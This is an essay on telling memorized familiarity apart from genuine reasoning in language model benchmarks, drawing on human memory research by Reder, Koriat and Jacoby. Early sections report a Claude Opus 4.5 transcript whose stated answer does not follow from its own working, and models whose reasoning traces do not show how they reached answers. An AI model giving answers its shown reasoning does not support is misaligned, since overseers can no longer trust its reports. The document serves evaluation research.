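# Telling Memorized Familiarity Apart from Genuine Reasoning in Language Model Evaluations

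## Familiarity, recollection and reasoning in people and in language models

Researchers compare language models mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on a very large amount of it. Much of this text comes from the public web, where many benchmark questions and their answers also appear, so a model may have been trained on a question before being tested on it. Psychologists faced a related problem with people much earlier. They distinguish familiarity, the sense of having come across something before, from recollection, which is remembering details about it, and they have designed experiments to separate the two.

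### One right answer, three routes

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a US school competition whose questions also serve as a benchmark. One of its problems is to find the probability that a random subset of the 15 whole numbers that divide 2025 has a least common multiple of 2025. The solver writes the probability as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and gives m + n. The correct answer is 237.

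The question and its answer appear together in published solutions, so a model that has memorized the pair can answer 237 without doing any mathematics. A model that has practised on many similar questions about random subsets can also put the new numbers into a familiar pattern, and it will be right as long as the new question fits that pattern.

The model can instead work out the answer. Since 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², the subset must contain a multiple of 81 and a multiple of 25. There are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 subsets, of which 4,096 contain no multiple of 81, 1,024 contain no multiple of 25, and 256 contain neither. That leaves 32,768 − 4,096 − 1,024 + 256 = 27,904 subsets. The probability is 27,904/32,768 = 109/128, so the answer is 109 + 128 = 237. The same steps would work for 1125. For the purposes of a test, reasoning means reaching an answer by steps that would also work on a new problem of the same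 kind.

A grading program compares only the final number with the key, so all three routes earn the same mark. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other with prior access to the answer key. Such cases are harder to tell apart in models because outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data.

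The AIME question is a real case, and Anthropic printed a transcript of it in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 4.5. The model reached the correct count of 27,904. It then subtracted one more for the empty set, which the count already excluded, and ended with the sum 27,903 + 32,768. That sum is 60,671, but the model gave 237 as its answer. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorization, and searched the training data to find rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers that its filters had missed.

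Without that search, the transcript would be weaker evidence than it looks. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors in several models' reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. One question concerned a woman who sells her ducks' eggs. The planted error, 3 + 4 = 6, led to $20 at the end of the trace, but the model's final answer was $18, which is correct. DeepSeek-R1 models recovered in this way on 55% to 78% of the tampered questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The models might have memorized the answers, so the researchers wrote new questions in the same style and kept them unpublished. The models still recovered. A model can therefore reach a right answer after wrong working through computation it never wrote down, and someone who has only the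 transcript cannot rule that out.

### Familiarity and recollection

The psychologist George Mandler distinguished familiarity from recollection with the example of a passenger who notices a man on a bus. The passenger feels sure of having seen the man before but cannot say where, which is familiarity. Recollection comes when the passenger remembers that he is the butcher, who usually stands behind a counter in an apron. *Dynamics and robustness of familiarity memory* (2007) describes recollection as requiring detailed information about an experienced event, whereas familiarity only separates what a person has met from what is new. Researchers usually describe familiarity as faster than recollection, and people who have very little time to decide rely mainly on familiarity. Some theorists treat the two as weaker and stronger degrees of a single memory signal.

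Familiarity alone will not give the passenger the man's name, but it might let him pick the name from a list. Similarly, familiarity with the right option can be enough to answer a multiple-choice exam question, while an open question requires the candidate to produce the answer. The question itself can also be familiar. Its familiarity carries no information about the answer, but it may contribute to what psychologists call a feeling of knowing, which is a person's judgment, before answering, that they can produce the answer.

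### What a model can have memorized

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains how a language model stores and produces text. The model is a large collection of numbers called weights. Training splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts each next token better. For example, a trained model gives "cat" a higher probability than "moon" after "The dog barked at the". To produce text, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The weights do not hold documents the way a database does, and even the people who build models generally cannot locate a given piece of information in them.

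"Memorized" can mean several things when applied to a language model. In the basic technical sense, a model has memorized a text if training has made it assign that text unusually high probability. Lemley and Cooper compare this to a loaded die, and they warn that the technical term doesn't imply a likeness to human memory. Still, this high probability is the nearest thing a model has to familiarity. *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023) treats it as familiarity and measures it with the model's loss, a number that falls as the probability of a text rises.

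A high probability does not by itself show that a model memorized a text, because capable models also assign high probability to stock phrases and predictable sentences they were not trained on. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore compare each text from the training data with similar texts from outside it. They gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it reproduced the next ten tokens. It did so for about 7.5% of the passages it had trained on and about 1.8% of comparable passages that it could not have seen. Predictability therefore accounted for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization at that length.

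Verbatim reproduction is a stricter sense of memorization. It corresponds to recollection because the model supplies specific text that the prompt does not contain. For example, given the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", Llama 3.1 70B continues with the text of the first *Harry Potter* book word for word. Asking a model to repeat a sentence after the user does not test recollection, and Cooper and colleagues found that models repeat sentences from their training data and unseen sentences equally well.

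A model can have the first kind of memory without the second, much as a person can recognise a page without being able to recite it. This is because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the model will produce the whole passage about 60% of the time. At 0.9 per token, it will do so about once in 200 attempts. Cooper and colleagues found that for some books, a 50-token passage with a probability of about 10⁻²⁷ could still count as memorized, because comparable unseen text scored lower. The model would not produce such a passage in any realistic number of attempts.

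A third sense, a direct link from a question to its answer, matters more for benchmarks than either of the other two. A model can have this link without having stored the question's wording. *FictionalQA* (2025) separates verbatim from factual memorization and notes that models very often learn a fact without memorizing any document that contains it. A model that could not recite the AIME question might still produce 237 when given it, and a search for verbatim recall would not detect the link.

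Links of this kind also seem to form in stages. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight models on invented facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They asked the models for the cure, and separately asked whether a named substance was the cure. The models learned to confirm the right answer first, and for a time they did so well above chance while giving almost no right answers themselves. Further training on unrelated facts damaged their ability to give answers more than their ability to confirm them. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one.

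The parallel with the bus passenger is close, but it is only between tasks. Recognition and recall are tasks an experimenter sets, and a person can recognise something through familiarity, recollection, or both.

### Contamination by test items and by practice

Contamination, or item contamination, is the presence of test questions, their answers or close copies of them in a model's training data. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from task contamination, in which the training data contain a benchmark's practice examples but not its test questions. They compare a hypothetical model that has seen three GSM8K-style problems with one that has seen 10,000. The next problem may still require real multi-step reasoning from the first model, but may be closer to muscle memory for the second.

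People become good at mathematics through practice, and nobody considers that cheating. Whether practice undermines a model's test score depends on what the score is supposed to establish. Angulo and colleagues count prior exposure as contamination only where it lets a system reach the score by some route other than the ability claimed. Training on ten thousand word problems is fair preparation if the claim is that a model can do word problems, but it undermines a claim that the model can reason about unfamiliar ones. Some questions can't be answered by reasoning and test only retrieval. Nwadike and colleagues cite a test item that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Someone who has never met the term "appeal to ignorance" could not derive it from the question.

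Practice on similar questions can raise a model's score on questions it has not seen. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form, using either exact copies or reworked versions. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the unseen half, so stored answers cannot account for the gain. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, training on exact copies of half the items added 11.5 points on those items and 6.5 on the rest. This suggests that more than half of the gain on the trained items would have come without training on those particular items.

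The researchers call such gains shallow because they mostly failed to carry over to related tests. This claim is less certain than the rest of their argument. The comparison test for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28%, when guessing would give about 24%, and the comparison test for ZebraLogic consisted of science questions. The model had also trained on worked solutions from a stronger model, so it may have learned a sound method that suits puzzles with this structure.

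Standard filters remove little reworded material. The best one removed 6.5% of the near-equivalents that Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's training data. Writing new questions after a model's training has ended does not solve the problem either, because a new question can follow an old template. Angulo and colleagues call this distributional contamination. To check for it, they suggest varying names, numbers and irrelevant clauses in ways that leave the required skill unchanged, and reporting how much the score changes.

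### Limits of the comparison with human memory

When people recollect something, they remember an episode. The bus passenger remembers the shop, the counter and perhaps the day. A language model has no known record of the occasion when it was trained on a particular text, and a model that reproduces a page of *Harry Potter* shows no sign of remembering that it was trained on the book.

A result in *Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) qualifies this. The researchers trained a small model on six successive batches of facts about people disguised under made-up names. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity could tell names in the first batch from names in the last with over 90% accuracy. After extra training, the model itself could correctly report a name's batch about 80% of the time. But the signal shifted when the researchers repeated a batch, and it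 grew with the amount of training. It seems to reflect how recent or strong the learning is, which is closer to familiarity than to the memory of an event.

A person feels familiarity and can act on it or distrust it, whereas researchers usually calculate a model's familiarity from outside. Whether the model itself uses familiarity when it states how sure it is is a separate question.

Familiarity and recollection are kinds of memory, while retrieval and inference are ways of producing an answer. A student who recalls a formula and then applies it to new figures is both recollecting and reasoning. The Claude transcript looks like a similar mixture, with mostly sound working and a final number that probably came from storage. Retrieving the number 237 counts as recollection, in the sense that applies to models, so familiarity should not be equated with a memorized answer, nor recollection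 treated as the honest alternative to one. Familiarity causes harm when a question looks so well known that a person or a model answers a version seen before, or is confident without good grounds.

Researchers have used experiments on people and on models to study where a right answer came from. They have also studied whether confidence in the answer depends on what the person or model can retrieve or work out, or only on how familiar the question looks.

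## How people decide whether to remember an answer or work it out

Someone who has to multiply 23 by 27 can search memory for the product or work it out on paper. The psychologist Lynne Reder proposed that people choose a method before they search memory, based on how familiar the question looks. Psychologists had long assumed that people always search memory first and try another method only if that fails, according to *Cognitive Illusions and Misinformation Effect*, a Carnegie Mellon University page on Reder's research. If Reder is right, a person can feel sure of knowing an answer they have never come across.

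### A choice in 850 milliseconds

In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) tested this idea with two-digit arithmetic problems, repeating some of them many times over a session. Participants knew none of the answers at first but gradually learned the answers to problems that came up often. On each trial they had 850 milliseconds to choose "retrieve" or "calculate". The researchers set this deadline so that nobody could recall the answer before choosing.

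Participants who chose "retrieve" then had to start answering within 1.4 seconds, which is too short to multiply two-digit numbers, while those who chose "calculate" had 20 seconds. Correct retrievals also earned much more than correct calculations, because cautious people would otherwise have calculated every time. *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997) used a variant of the task and gave 50 points for a correct retrieval and 5 for a correct calculation.

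Under these payoffs, a participant who calculates correctly nine times out of ten earns an average of 4.5 points per trial, so retrieval is the better choice once its chance of success exceeds 9%. Participants who chose "retrieve" were therefore not necessarily certain of the answer.

Even so, participants could usually produce the answer when they chose "retrieve" and usually could not when they chose "calculate". Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in *Knowing we know before we know*, report a d′ of 2.04 for the 1992 participants. This measures how well the choices separate known answers from unknown ones, with zero being no better than guessing. Under standard assumptions, 2.04 means that a random known problem would give a stronger feeling of knowing than a random unknown one about 93% of the time.

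When someone has seen a problem many times, it is familiar and they are also likely to know the answer, so this accuracy does not show which of the two their choices depended on. To separate the two, Reder and Ritter varied how often participants saw whole problems and how often they saw the parts. Exposure to the parts predicted the choices better than knowledge of the answer did.

The clearest evidence came from problems with a switched operator. In the first experiment, which mixed multiplication with addition, many participants always chose "retrieve" for the additions and then added quickly. For the second experiment, Reder and Ritter replaced addition with an invented operation, written #, that nobody could do as quickly. Participants practised 18 problems over 200 trials, half with each operator. Among these trials, they inserted problems that paired familiar numbers with the other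 operator, so a person who had practised 23 × 14 might see 23 # 14. Participants had never worked out the answers to these switched problems, yet they chose "retrieve" for them as often as for the problems they had practised.

### Ruling out a glimpse of a stored answer

This result has another possible explanation. A participant who glances at 23 # 14 may mistake it for 23 × 14 and begin to recall the stored product. The choice would then depend on this partly recalled answer, even though it is wrong. Schunn and colleagues call this the early-read hypothesis. To test it, they needed problems that would become familiar while their answers did not.

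The researchers recruited 25 students and graduates and analysed the results of 20. They excluded four who had chosen "retrieve" on fewer than 30 of the 252 trials and one who did not finish. Half the problems used multiplication and half used #. To work out 52 # 34, a participant adds the tens digits (5 + 3 = 8) and the units digits (2 + 4 = 6), multiplies the two sums together and then by three, and keeps the last two digits of the result. Since 8 × 6 × 3 = 144, the answer is 44. Because of a misprint in the 1992 article, the first six participants learned a different rule for #, but this made no difference on any measure the researchers checked.

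Each participant saw 16 problems, which appeared 7, 14 or 28 times each. Participants answered twelve of them every time and could then study the correct answer. For the other four, on an average of five showings out of seven, the screen went blank right after participants chose whether to remember the answer or work it out, so they neither gave an answer nor saw one. The remaining two showings worked like those of the other problems, which kept participants from learning that they could ignore these four. Each blank trial should make "retrieve" more likely the next time if people choose by familiarity, but should have no effect if they choose by retrieving an answer early.

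Participants chose "retrieve" on 33.8% of multiplication trials and 38.9% of # trials, typically after about 0.6 seconds. About two-thirds of the answers that followed were correct. Participants knew the answers to the four special problems 9.6% of the time, against 25.9% for ordinary problems. But when a participant had spent the same total time on special and ordinary problems, Schunn and colleagues found no difference in how often people chose "retrieve". Among the special problems, "retrieve" became more likely with each additional showing, and slightly less likely with each showing that the participant had answered. The number of showings had no separate effect on how quickly participants answered. The blank trials apparently made the problems seem known without making their answers easier to recall.

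Comparing problems by total time needs some care because the total includes time spent answering and studying the answer, so a special problem needed more showings than an ordinary one to reach the same total. Across all 16 problems, showings that participants answered also had a separate effect on the choice. Schunn and colleagues suggest that working on a problem makes it more familiar than just looking at it, but a supporter of the early-read hypothesis could attribute this effect to the stored answer instead. The effect of the blank trials is much harder to explain under that hypothesis.

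### The same test a day later

In all of these choices, participants had seen the problems within the past hour or so. The psychologist Robert Siegler pointed out that the fainter familiarity left after a longer delay might not be enough to guide a choice. Schunn and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment over two days, with 29 participants, and analysed the results of 25. On the first day participants practised 16 problems, seeing each one 12, 18 or 27 times. On the second day they practised 16 new problems, mixed with 24 switched problems that appeared only once, 16 from the day before and eight from the same day. Participants now typed their answers in full, and had 2.5 seconds after choosing "retrieve" or 30 seconds after choosing "calculate".

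The same-day problems gave the same result as in 1992. Switching the operator had no detectable effect on whether participants chose to remember an answer or work it out, although they knew the answers to only 3.1% of the switched problems, compared with 35.6% of those they were practising.

The evidence for an effect after 24 hours is weaker. Participants chose "retrieve" somewhat more often for switched problems whose originals they had seen more often the day before, but the differences were small and not statistically significant. After the researchers excluded seven people who had chosen "retrieve" very rarely or very often, the effect came close to significance (p < .06).

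They also tried predicting choices on the switched version from how often a participant had chosen "retrieve" for the original problem on the first day. The two correlated strongly (0.71), while the rate of successful retrievals on the first day did not improve the prediction. However, some people choose "retrieve" more readily than others, and they would do so on both days whatever the problem. The reported degrees of freedom (397, from 25 participants with 16 problems each) suggest that the analysis did not correct for this, so part of the correlation may reflect differences between people.

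### How familiarity could produce the choice

If judging whether an answer is in memory takes as much effort as retrieving it, people might as well try to retrieve it rather than judge familiarity first. Schunn and colleagues addressed this puzzle with SAC ("source of activation confusion"), a computer simulation of memory in which the feeling of knowing arises during retrieval, before the answer is found.

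SAC is a network of nodes that stand for numbers, operators, whole problems and answers. The nodes for 23, × and 14 all have links to the node for 23 × 14, which has a link to its answer. Each node has a long-term strength B, which grows when the item appears and then fades:

B = c Σ tᵢ^(−d)

Here tᵢ is the number of trials since the i-th appearance, and the constants c and d are 5 and 0.175. A single appearance therefore adds 5 units of strength one trial later, 3.3 units after ten trials and 1.1 units after 4,800 trials, which is the figure the researchers used to represent 24 hours. The strength S of the link from node s to node r follows a similar rule, where tᵢ counts the trials since the two items' i-th appearance together:

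S(s,r) = Σ tᵢ^(−0.12)

When a problem appears on the screen, its two numbers and its operator each receive 50 units of activation. Each of these nodes divides its activation among its links in proportion to their strength. A node with links of strength 1, 2 and 3, for example, sends a sixth of its activation along the first, a third along the second and half along the third. The gain for a problem node r is the sum of what it receives from every node s:

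ΔA(r) = Σₛ A(s) × S(s,r) / Σᵢ S(s,i)

This division explains why switching the operator makes so little difference. In the first 1997 experiment, each number belonged to two problems and each operator to eight. If all the links were equally strong, each number would send 25 units to a given problem's node, but the operator would send only 6.25. Seeing 23 # 14 would therefore activate the node for 23 × 14 almost as much as seeing 23 × 14 itself.

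The probability of choosing "retrieve" depends on the activation A of the most active problem node, which may belong to a similar problem and not to the one on the screen:

P = N[(A − T)/σ]

N is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of the value in brackets, T is the person's own threshold and σ is 45. Someone whose activation is at the threshold chooses "retrieve" half the time. If the activation is 6.25 units lower, they choose it about 44% of the time.

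After each trial, activation quickly falls back toward the node's long-term strength:

ΔA = −p(A − B)

With p at 0.8, a node with a strength of 20 and an activation of 60 drops to an activation of 28 after one trial and 20.3 after three, so almost nothing but long-term strength can carry over from earlier trials. In SAC, activation reaches the problem node before it reaches the answer, so the feeling of knowing comes before retrieval and takes no extra work.

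Given the same sequence of problems that each participant had seen, the simulation accounted for 85% of the variance in the 1992 choices. With the same constants, and adjustments only for individual participants, it accounted for 69% in the first 1997 experiment. A version that kept each person's threshold but scrambled the order of the predictions still accounted for 54% of the 1992 variance, which makes these figures less impressive. Schunn and colleagues also accept that other kinds of memory model could fit the data. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for the role of familiarity than for this particular network.

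### Retrieval first, or a race

In Siegler's older models, people always try retrieval first and calculate only if they can't retrieve a strong enough answer in time. Gordon Logan proposed in 1988 that retrieval and calculation start together, and the person gives whichever answer arrives first. In his theory, each stored instance of an answer speeds up its retrieval, so practice gradually replaces calculation with memory.

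Neither account easily explains the choices people made. Participants had no stored answers to the switched problems, so retrieval could not have won a race against calculation. Logan's theory also cannot explain the choices by supposing that participants overlooked the operator, because it holds that calculation starts immediately, and calculation cannot start without the operator. The blank trials are a problem for both accounts because they left no stored answers but still made people more likely to choose "retrieve".

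Schunn and colleagues argue that people normally choose a method before answering, not only when experimenters tell them to. They cite a 1987 result of Reder's: people took as long simply to answer a question as they took, in total, to report a choice of method and then answer. We would expect the times to match if people make such a choice anyway.

Paynter and colleagues used electrodes on the scalp to look for signs of this choice in the brain. They compared problems that participants had seen equally often, between 11 and 20 times. The signal on trials where participants went on to retrieve the right answer differed from the signal on calculation trials about 200 milliseconds after the problem appeared, much earlier than anyone could give an answer. Because the problems were equally practised, the number of showings cannot explain this difference, so the signal must also reflect something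 else. The researchers suggest that it reflects how easily the person perceives the problem. They had too few switched problems to analyse, so the recordings do not show what happens when familiarity is misleading.

Besides familiarity, the choice depends on how often searching memory has worked. Spehn and Reder (2000), in *The Unconscious Feeling of Knowing*, describe an experiment in which people read stories and then judged whether statements about them were plausible. For one group, 80% of the plausible statements had appeared in the story, so searching memory usually worked. For another group, only 20% had. Response times showed that the groups came to rely on memory to different degrees, but participants did not report noticing the proportions or their own strategies. People's accounts of how they reached an answer can therefore leave out a method they used.

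### Clues that come to mind during a search

The arithmetic experiments measured the feeling of knowing before any search of memory. Most earlier studies measured it afterwards, by asking people who had failed to recall an answer how likely they were to recognise it in a list. Koriat (1993) argued that this later feeling is a by-product of the search. Even a failed search brings up fragments and associations, and the feeling is stronger when there are more of them and when they come more easily. On this view, known as the accessibility account, wrong fragments strengthen the feeling as much as right ones, because people have no direct way to tell them apart.

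*The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) describes an experiment by Koriat in which participants studied a nonsense string of letters, tried to recall it, and then rated their chances of recognising it among similar strings. Their ratings rose with both the number of correct letters they recalled and the number of incorrect ones. The ratings still predicted recognition fairly well, with a correlation of 0.55, but a count of all the letters recalled, right or wrong, did just as well (0.58). The amount recalled is usually a good guide because most of what comes to mind is correct.

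The feeling of knowing is a poor guide when a question brings mostly wrong answers to mind. Researchers asked Israeli participants which US state Yale University is in. None of them knew, but 42% gave an answer, and together they named at least nine states. Many of those who gave no answer still had a strong feeling of knowing. For deceptive questions like this, people with a stronger feeling of knowing can be less likely to recognise the right answer.

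Evidence from word pairs supports cue familiarity, the idea that the feeling of knowing an answer comes from the words of the question. In *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992) had participants rate the pleasantness of some of the cue words. This strengthened their feeling of knowing the paired words but did not help them recall those words. When participants had to generate the paired words themselves instead of reading them, recall improved but the feeling of knowing did not change.

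Koriat and Levy-Sadot reply that this result counts against a different theory, in which the feeling depends on how easily the correct answer can be retrieved. In the accessibility account, the feeling depends on everything that comes to mind, including wrong answers. Making a cue more familiar may also bring more possible answers to mind, and if it does, the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

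They propose that both are right, but at different moments. The familiarity of the question quickly produces a feeling of knowing, which determines whether the person searches memory. If the person does search, whatever comes to mind strengthens or weakens that feeling. To test this, they used general knowledge questions that varied independently in how familiar their wording was and how many possible answers they tended to bring to mind. Both factors strengthened the feeling of knowing, but the number of possible answers did so mostly when the question was familiar. This pattern appeared again when participants had to delay their judgments, but not when they had to judge immediately.

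Spehn and Reder had already objected that an earlier statement of this view gives familiarity no role beyond allowing a search to begin. In their view, the early feeling itself determines how a person will answer, usually without the person's awareness. People notice the feeling only when it persists after a search fails, as when a name is on the tip of the tongue. Spehn and Reder cite the blank trials as evidence against accessibility. But participants in that experiment had to choose within 850 milliseconds, and familiarity dominates such early judgments in the combined model too. The blank trials therefore count against accessibility as an explanation of quick choices, but have little bearing on the slower judgments that Koriat studied.

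### What a version for language models would need

To repeat the arithmetic experiments with a language model, researchers would need to control the model's training data. They could invent an operation like # and train the model on some problems with their answers and on others without. Davidson and colleagues' work with invented facts shows that such control is feasible. It could even be stricter than in the human experiment, where participants had to answer the special problems some of the time, because a model could be trained on a question hundreds of times without ever being given its answer.

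The test would also need switched problems and an operation that the model cannot do without writing out the steps. Otherwise it would have the same flaw as Reder and Ritter's first experiment, in which people chose "retrieve" for additions because they could add fast enough.

Finally, the model would have to begin its response by choosing "retrieve" or "calculate", then give the answer at once if it chose "retrieve" or be allowed to write out its working if it chose "calculate". It would also have to be told how its answers would be scored, because the human participants chose under a tenfold difference in reward. If it chose "retrieve" more often for questions it had seen many times without answers, and as often for switched problems as for the originals, its choices would seem to depend on how familiar the question was. Asking a model whether it knows an answer, or giving it an altered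 version of a known problem, covers only part of this design.

The deadline is the hardest thing to reproduce. A person has little chance of recalling a product in 850 milliseconds, but a model processes the whole question before it produces its first word. Phan and colleagues found that a model can also reach an answer through computation it never writes down. A model that chooses "retrieve" might therefore already have found the answer, even if it has to choose before answering. The main safeguard would be the questions that the model had seen only without answers, because it would have no stored answers to find for those.

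## Jacoby's method for separating two kinds of memory

In Reder's experiments, familiarity influenced how people tried to answer a question. The psychologist Larry Jacoby showed in his own experiments that familiarity can also lead people directly to a wrong answer. From this work he developed a pair of equations that estimate how much recollection and familiarity each contribute to performance on a memory test.

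### False fame

In *Becoming Famous Overnight*, Jacoby, Brown and colleagues (1989) had 36 students read aloud a list of non-famous names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. Half the names appeared once and half appeared four times. The students thought the researchers were interested in their pronunciation.

The students then judged whether each name on a second list was famous. For two groups of 12 students, this list mixed the 40 names they had read with 20 new nonfamous names and 60 names of moderately famous people, such as Roger Bannister and Christopher Wren. The researchers had looked for famous names that students would recognise without being able to say what the person had done, so that the students would judge by familiarity. One group took the test immediately and the other a day later. The researchers told both groups beforehand that every name they had read aloud was nonfamous, so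 a student who remembered a name from the first list could reject it with certainty.

Share of names that students judged famous:

| Time of test | New nonfamous names | Nonfamous names read once | Nonfamous names read four times | Famous names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 21% | 12% | 3% | 64% |
| Next day | 8% | 16% | 8% | 55% |

On the immediate test, students were less likely to call a name famous if they had read it, because they remembered where they had seen it. A day later, they answered "famous" twice as often for names they had read once as for new names. The names they had read still seemed familiar, but the students no longer connected that familiarity with the list.

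The share of names read once that students called famous rose only from 12% to 16% overnight. Most of the change came from the new names, because students tested the next day were more reluctant to call any name famous. The evidence for false fame is therefore the gap between old and new names on the same test. The size of that gap is uncertain because each group had only 12 students.

In an ordinary memory test, recollection and familiarity both lead to the answer "yes", so a correct answer does not show which one produced it. In the fame test, familiarity leads to the answer "famous", but a student who recollects the name from the list says "nonfamous". So if students call old names famous more often than new ones, the excess must come from familiarity. Jacoby built his later method on this opposition between the two.

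Some of the errors arose because students did not think to check where they had seen a name. In a second experiment, 32 students read a list of 150 nonfamous names, 15 of which appeared in a fame test soon afterwards. Students who judged only fame called 38% of these old names and 32% of the new nonfamous names famous. Other students, who also had to say after each fame judgment whether the name had been on the list, called 20% of the old names and 23% of the new ones famous. They were more cautious about all names, but the extra question also removed the bias toward old ones.

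Distraction can have the same effect as a day's delay. In *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989) had 40 students read nonfamous names, while half the students also listened to a stream of digits for runs of three odd numbers. The undistracted students later called 19% of the names they had read famous, compared with 31% of new nonfamous names. The distracted students called 27% of the names they had read famous, compared with 17% of the new ones. In a recognition test afterwards, the undistracted students recognised 63% of the names they had read and the distracted students 30%.

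The researchers used these figures to estimate the effect of familiarity alone. Students would reject any name they recognised from the list, so familiarity could mislead them only about names they didn't recognise. Undistracted students failed to recognise 37% of the old names and called 19% of all old names famous, so they called about half of the unrecognised ones famous (0.19/0.37 = 0.51). For distracted students, the result is 0.27/0.70 = 0.39. The same calculation for new names gives 0.31 for undistracted students and 0.19 for distracted ones. In both groups, having read a name earlier made students 20 percentage points more likely to call it famous when they didn't recognise it. Distraction halved recognition but apparently did not reduce the gain in familiarity.

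Distraction during the fame test also produced false fame. Distracted students called 28% of old names and 14% of new nonfamous names famous, compared with 13% and 18% for undistracted students. The researchers excluded 11 of the 27 students in the distracted group because they missed too many runs of odd digits. The excluded students judged names much as undistracted students did, possibly because they could not stop checking their memory for the list.

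### Two conditions and two equations

The calculation for unrecognised names needed a separate recognition test, which people might approach differently from a fame test. In 1991 Jacoby published a method called process dissociation, which estimates recollection and familiarity by giving the same memory test with two sets of instructions. Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, describes one of the original experiments. Participants first read some words and solved anagrams to find others. They then heard more words and repeated each one aloud. In the "inclusion" condition of the memory test, they had to answer "old" to every word from either phase, and in the "exclusion" condition, only to words they had heard.

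A participant who had read the word "table" in the first phase should answer "old" in the inclusion condition, and either recollection or familiarity would be enough. In the exclusion condition the correct answer is "new". Someone who recollects reading the word will get this right, but someone who finds it familiar without recollecting where it came from will wrongly answer "old". If R is the probability of recollecting the word and F is the probability that it seems familiar enough to accept, the rates of "old" answers are:

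Inclusion = R + F(1 − R)

Exclusion = F(1 − R)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives R, which can then be used to find F:

R = Inclusion − Exclusion

F = Exclusion / (1 − R)

Suppose participants answer "old" to 80% of the words they read when told to include them and to 30% when told to exclude them. Then R = 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, and F = 0.30/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60. F is twice the 30% error rate because familiarity can cause an error only on the half of the words that people do not recollect. The earlier calculation for unrecognised names also divided by 1 − R.

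Across the three experiments in Jacoby's 1991 paper, dividing people's attention greatly reduced estimated recollection but had little effect on estimated familiarity. Jacoby, Toth and Yonelinas, in *Separating Conscious and Unconscious Influences of Memory* (1993), found the same pattern when people completed words from their first few letters. McCabe, Roediger and Karpicke (2010) found it in free recall, in which people list whatever they remember. Automatic memory contributed to free recall too, although researchers often treat the task as a pure measure of recollection.

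In 1997, Jacoby and two colleagues reviewed 20 such studies, which compared full with divided attention, younger with older adults, or slow with fast responses. According to Balota, these differences changed R by an average of 0.24 and F by only 0.002.

### What the estimates assume

The equations treat recollection and familiarity as independent, meaning that a word someone recollects is no more or less likely to seem familiar than any other word. *A meta-analysis of event-related potential correlates of recognition memory* lists two alternative assumptions, that the processes never occur together or that everything a person recollects is also familiar. The choice among the three assumptions changes the estimate of F but not of R.

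For example, suppose that distraction changes the scores above from 80% and 30% to 68% and 48%. Recollection falls from 0.50 to 0.20. What happens to familiarity depends on the assumption:

| Relation between the processes | F with full attention | F with distraction |
|---|---|---|
| They never occur together | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| They are independent | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Everything recollected is also familiar | 0.80 | 0.68 |

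The same scores could therefore mean that distraction increased familiarity, reduced it or left it unchanged. According to the meta-analysis, the relation that implies an increase is incompatible with most of the evidence, but the other two relations remain possible.

Jacoby argued that the stable estimates of F are evidence for independence. If independence did not hold, it would be a strange coincidence for F to stay the same across studies while R changed. The argument is fairly persuasive with 20 studies behind it, but it relies on the assumption that distraction and ageing do not affect familiarity, which is part of what the method was meant to find out.

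In 1995, Tim Curran and Douglas Hintzman challenged the assumption that the two processes are independent by showing that estimates of R and F were correlated in their experiments. Jacoby and Patrick Shrout replied that averaging across words can produce such a correlation even if the processes are independent each time a person sees a particular word, because some words are easier than others both to recollect and to find familiar. A later statistical analysis by Jeffrey Rouder and colleagues supported this reply.

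In 1997 Curran and Hintzman reported that giving people more time to study words raised R but lowered F, although extra study should not make a word less familiar. Jacoby suspected that their participants were thinking of the first word that fitted and then checking whether they recognised it. The equations do not describe this strategy, because recollection then depends on which word comes to mind first. He got the same result with their instructions, but not with instructions that discouraged the check. The equations can give misleading estimates when participants use a strategy the researchers did not intend, and researchers may not be able to tell from the scores alone that this has happened.

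Process dissociation also assumes that R and F are the same in both conditions. *Some Problems With the Process-Dissociation Approach to Memory* reports that the estimate of familiarity changed with the mix of words in the test and with whether people took the test under full or divided attention, which should not happen if familiarity is automatic. The fame experiments also give reason to doubt the assumption, because students used their memory of the list more when a question drew attention to it, and exclusion instructions also draw attention to where a word came from. If people recollect more under exclusion than under inclusion, subtracting one score from the other no longer gives R.

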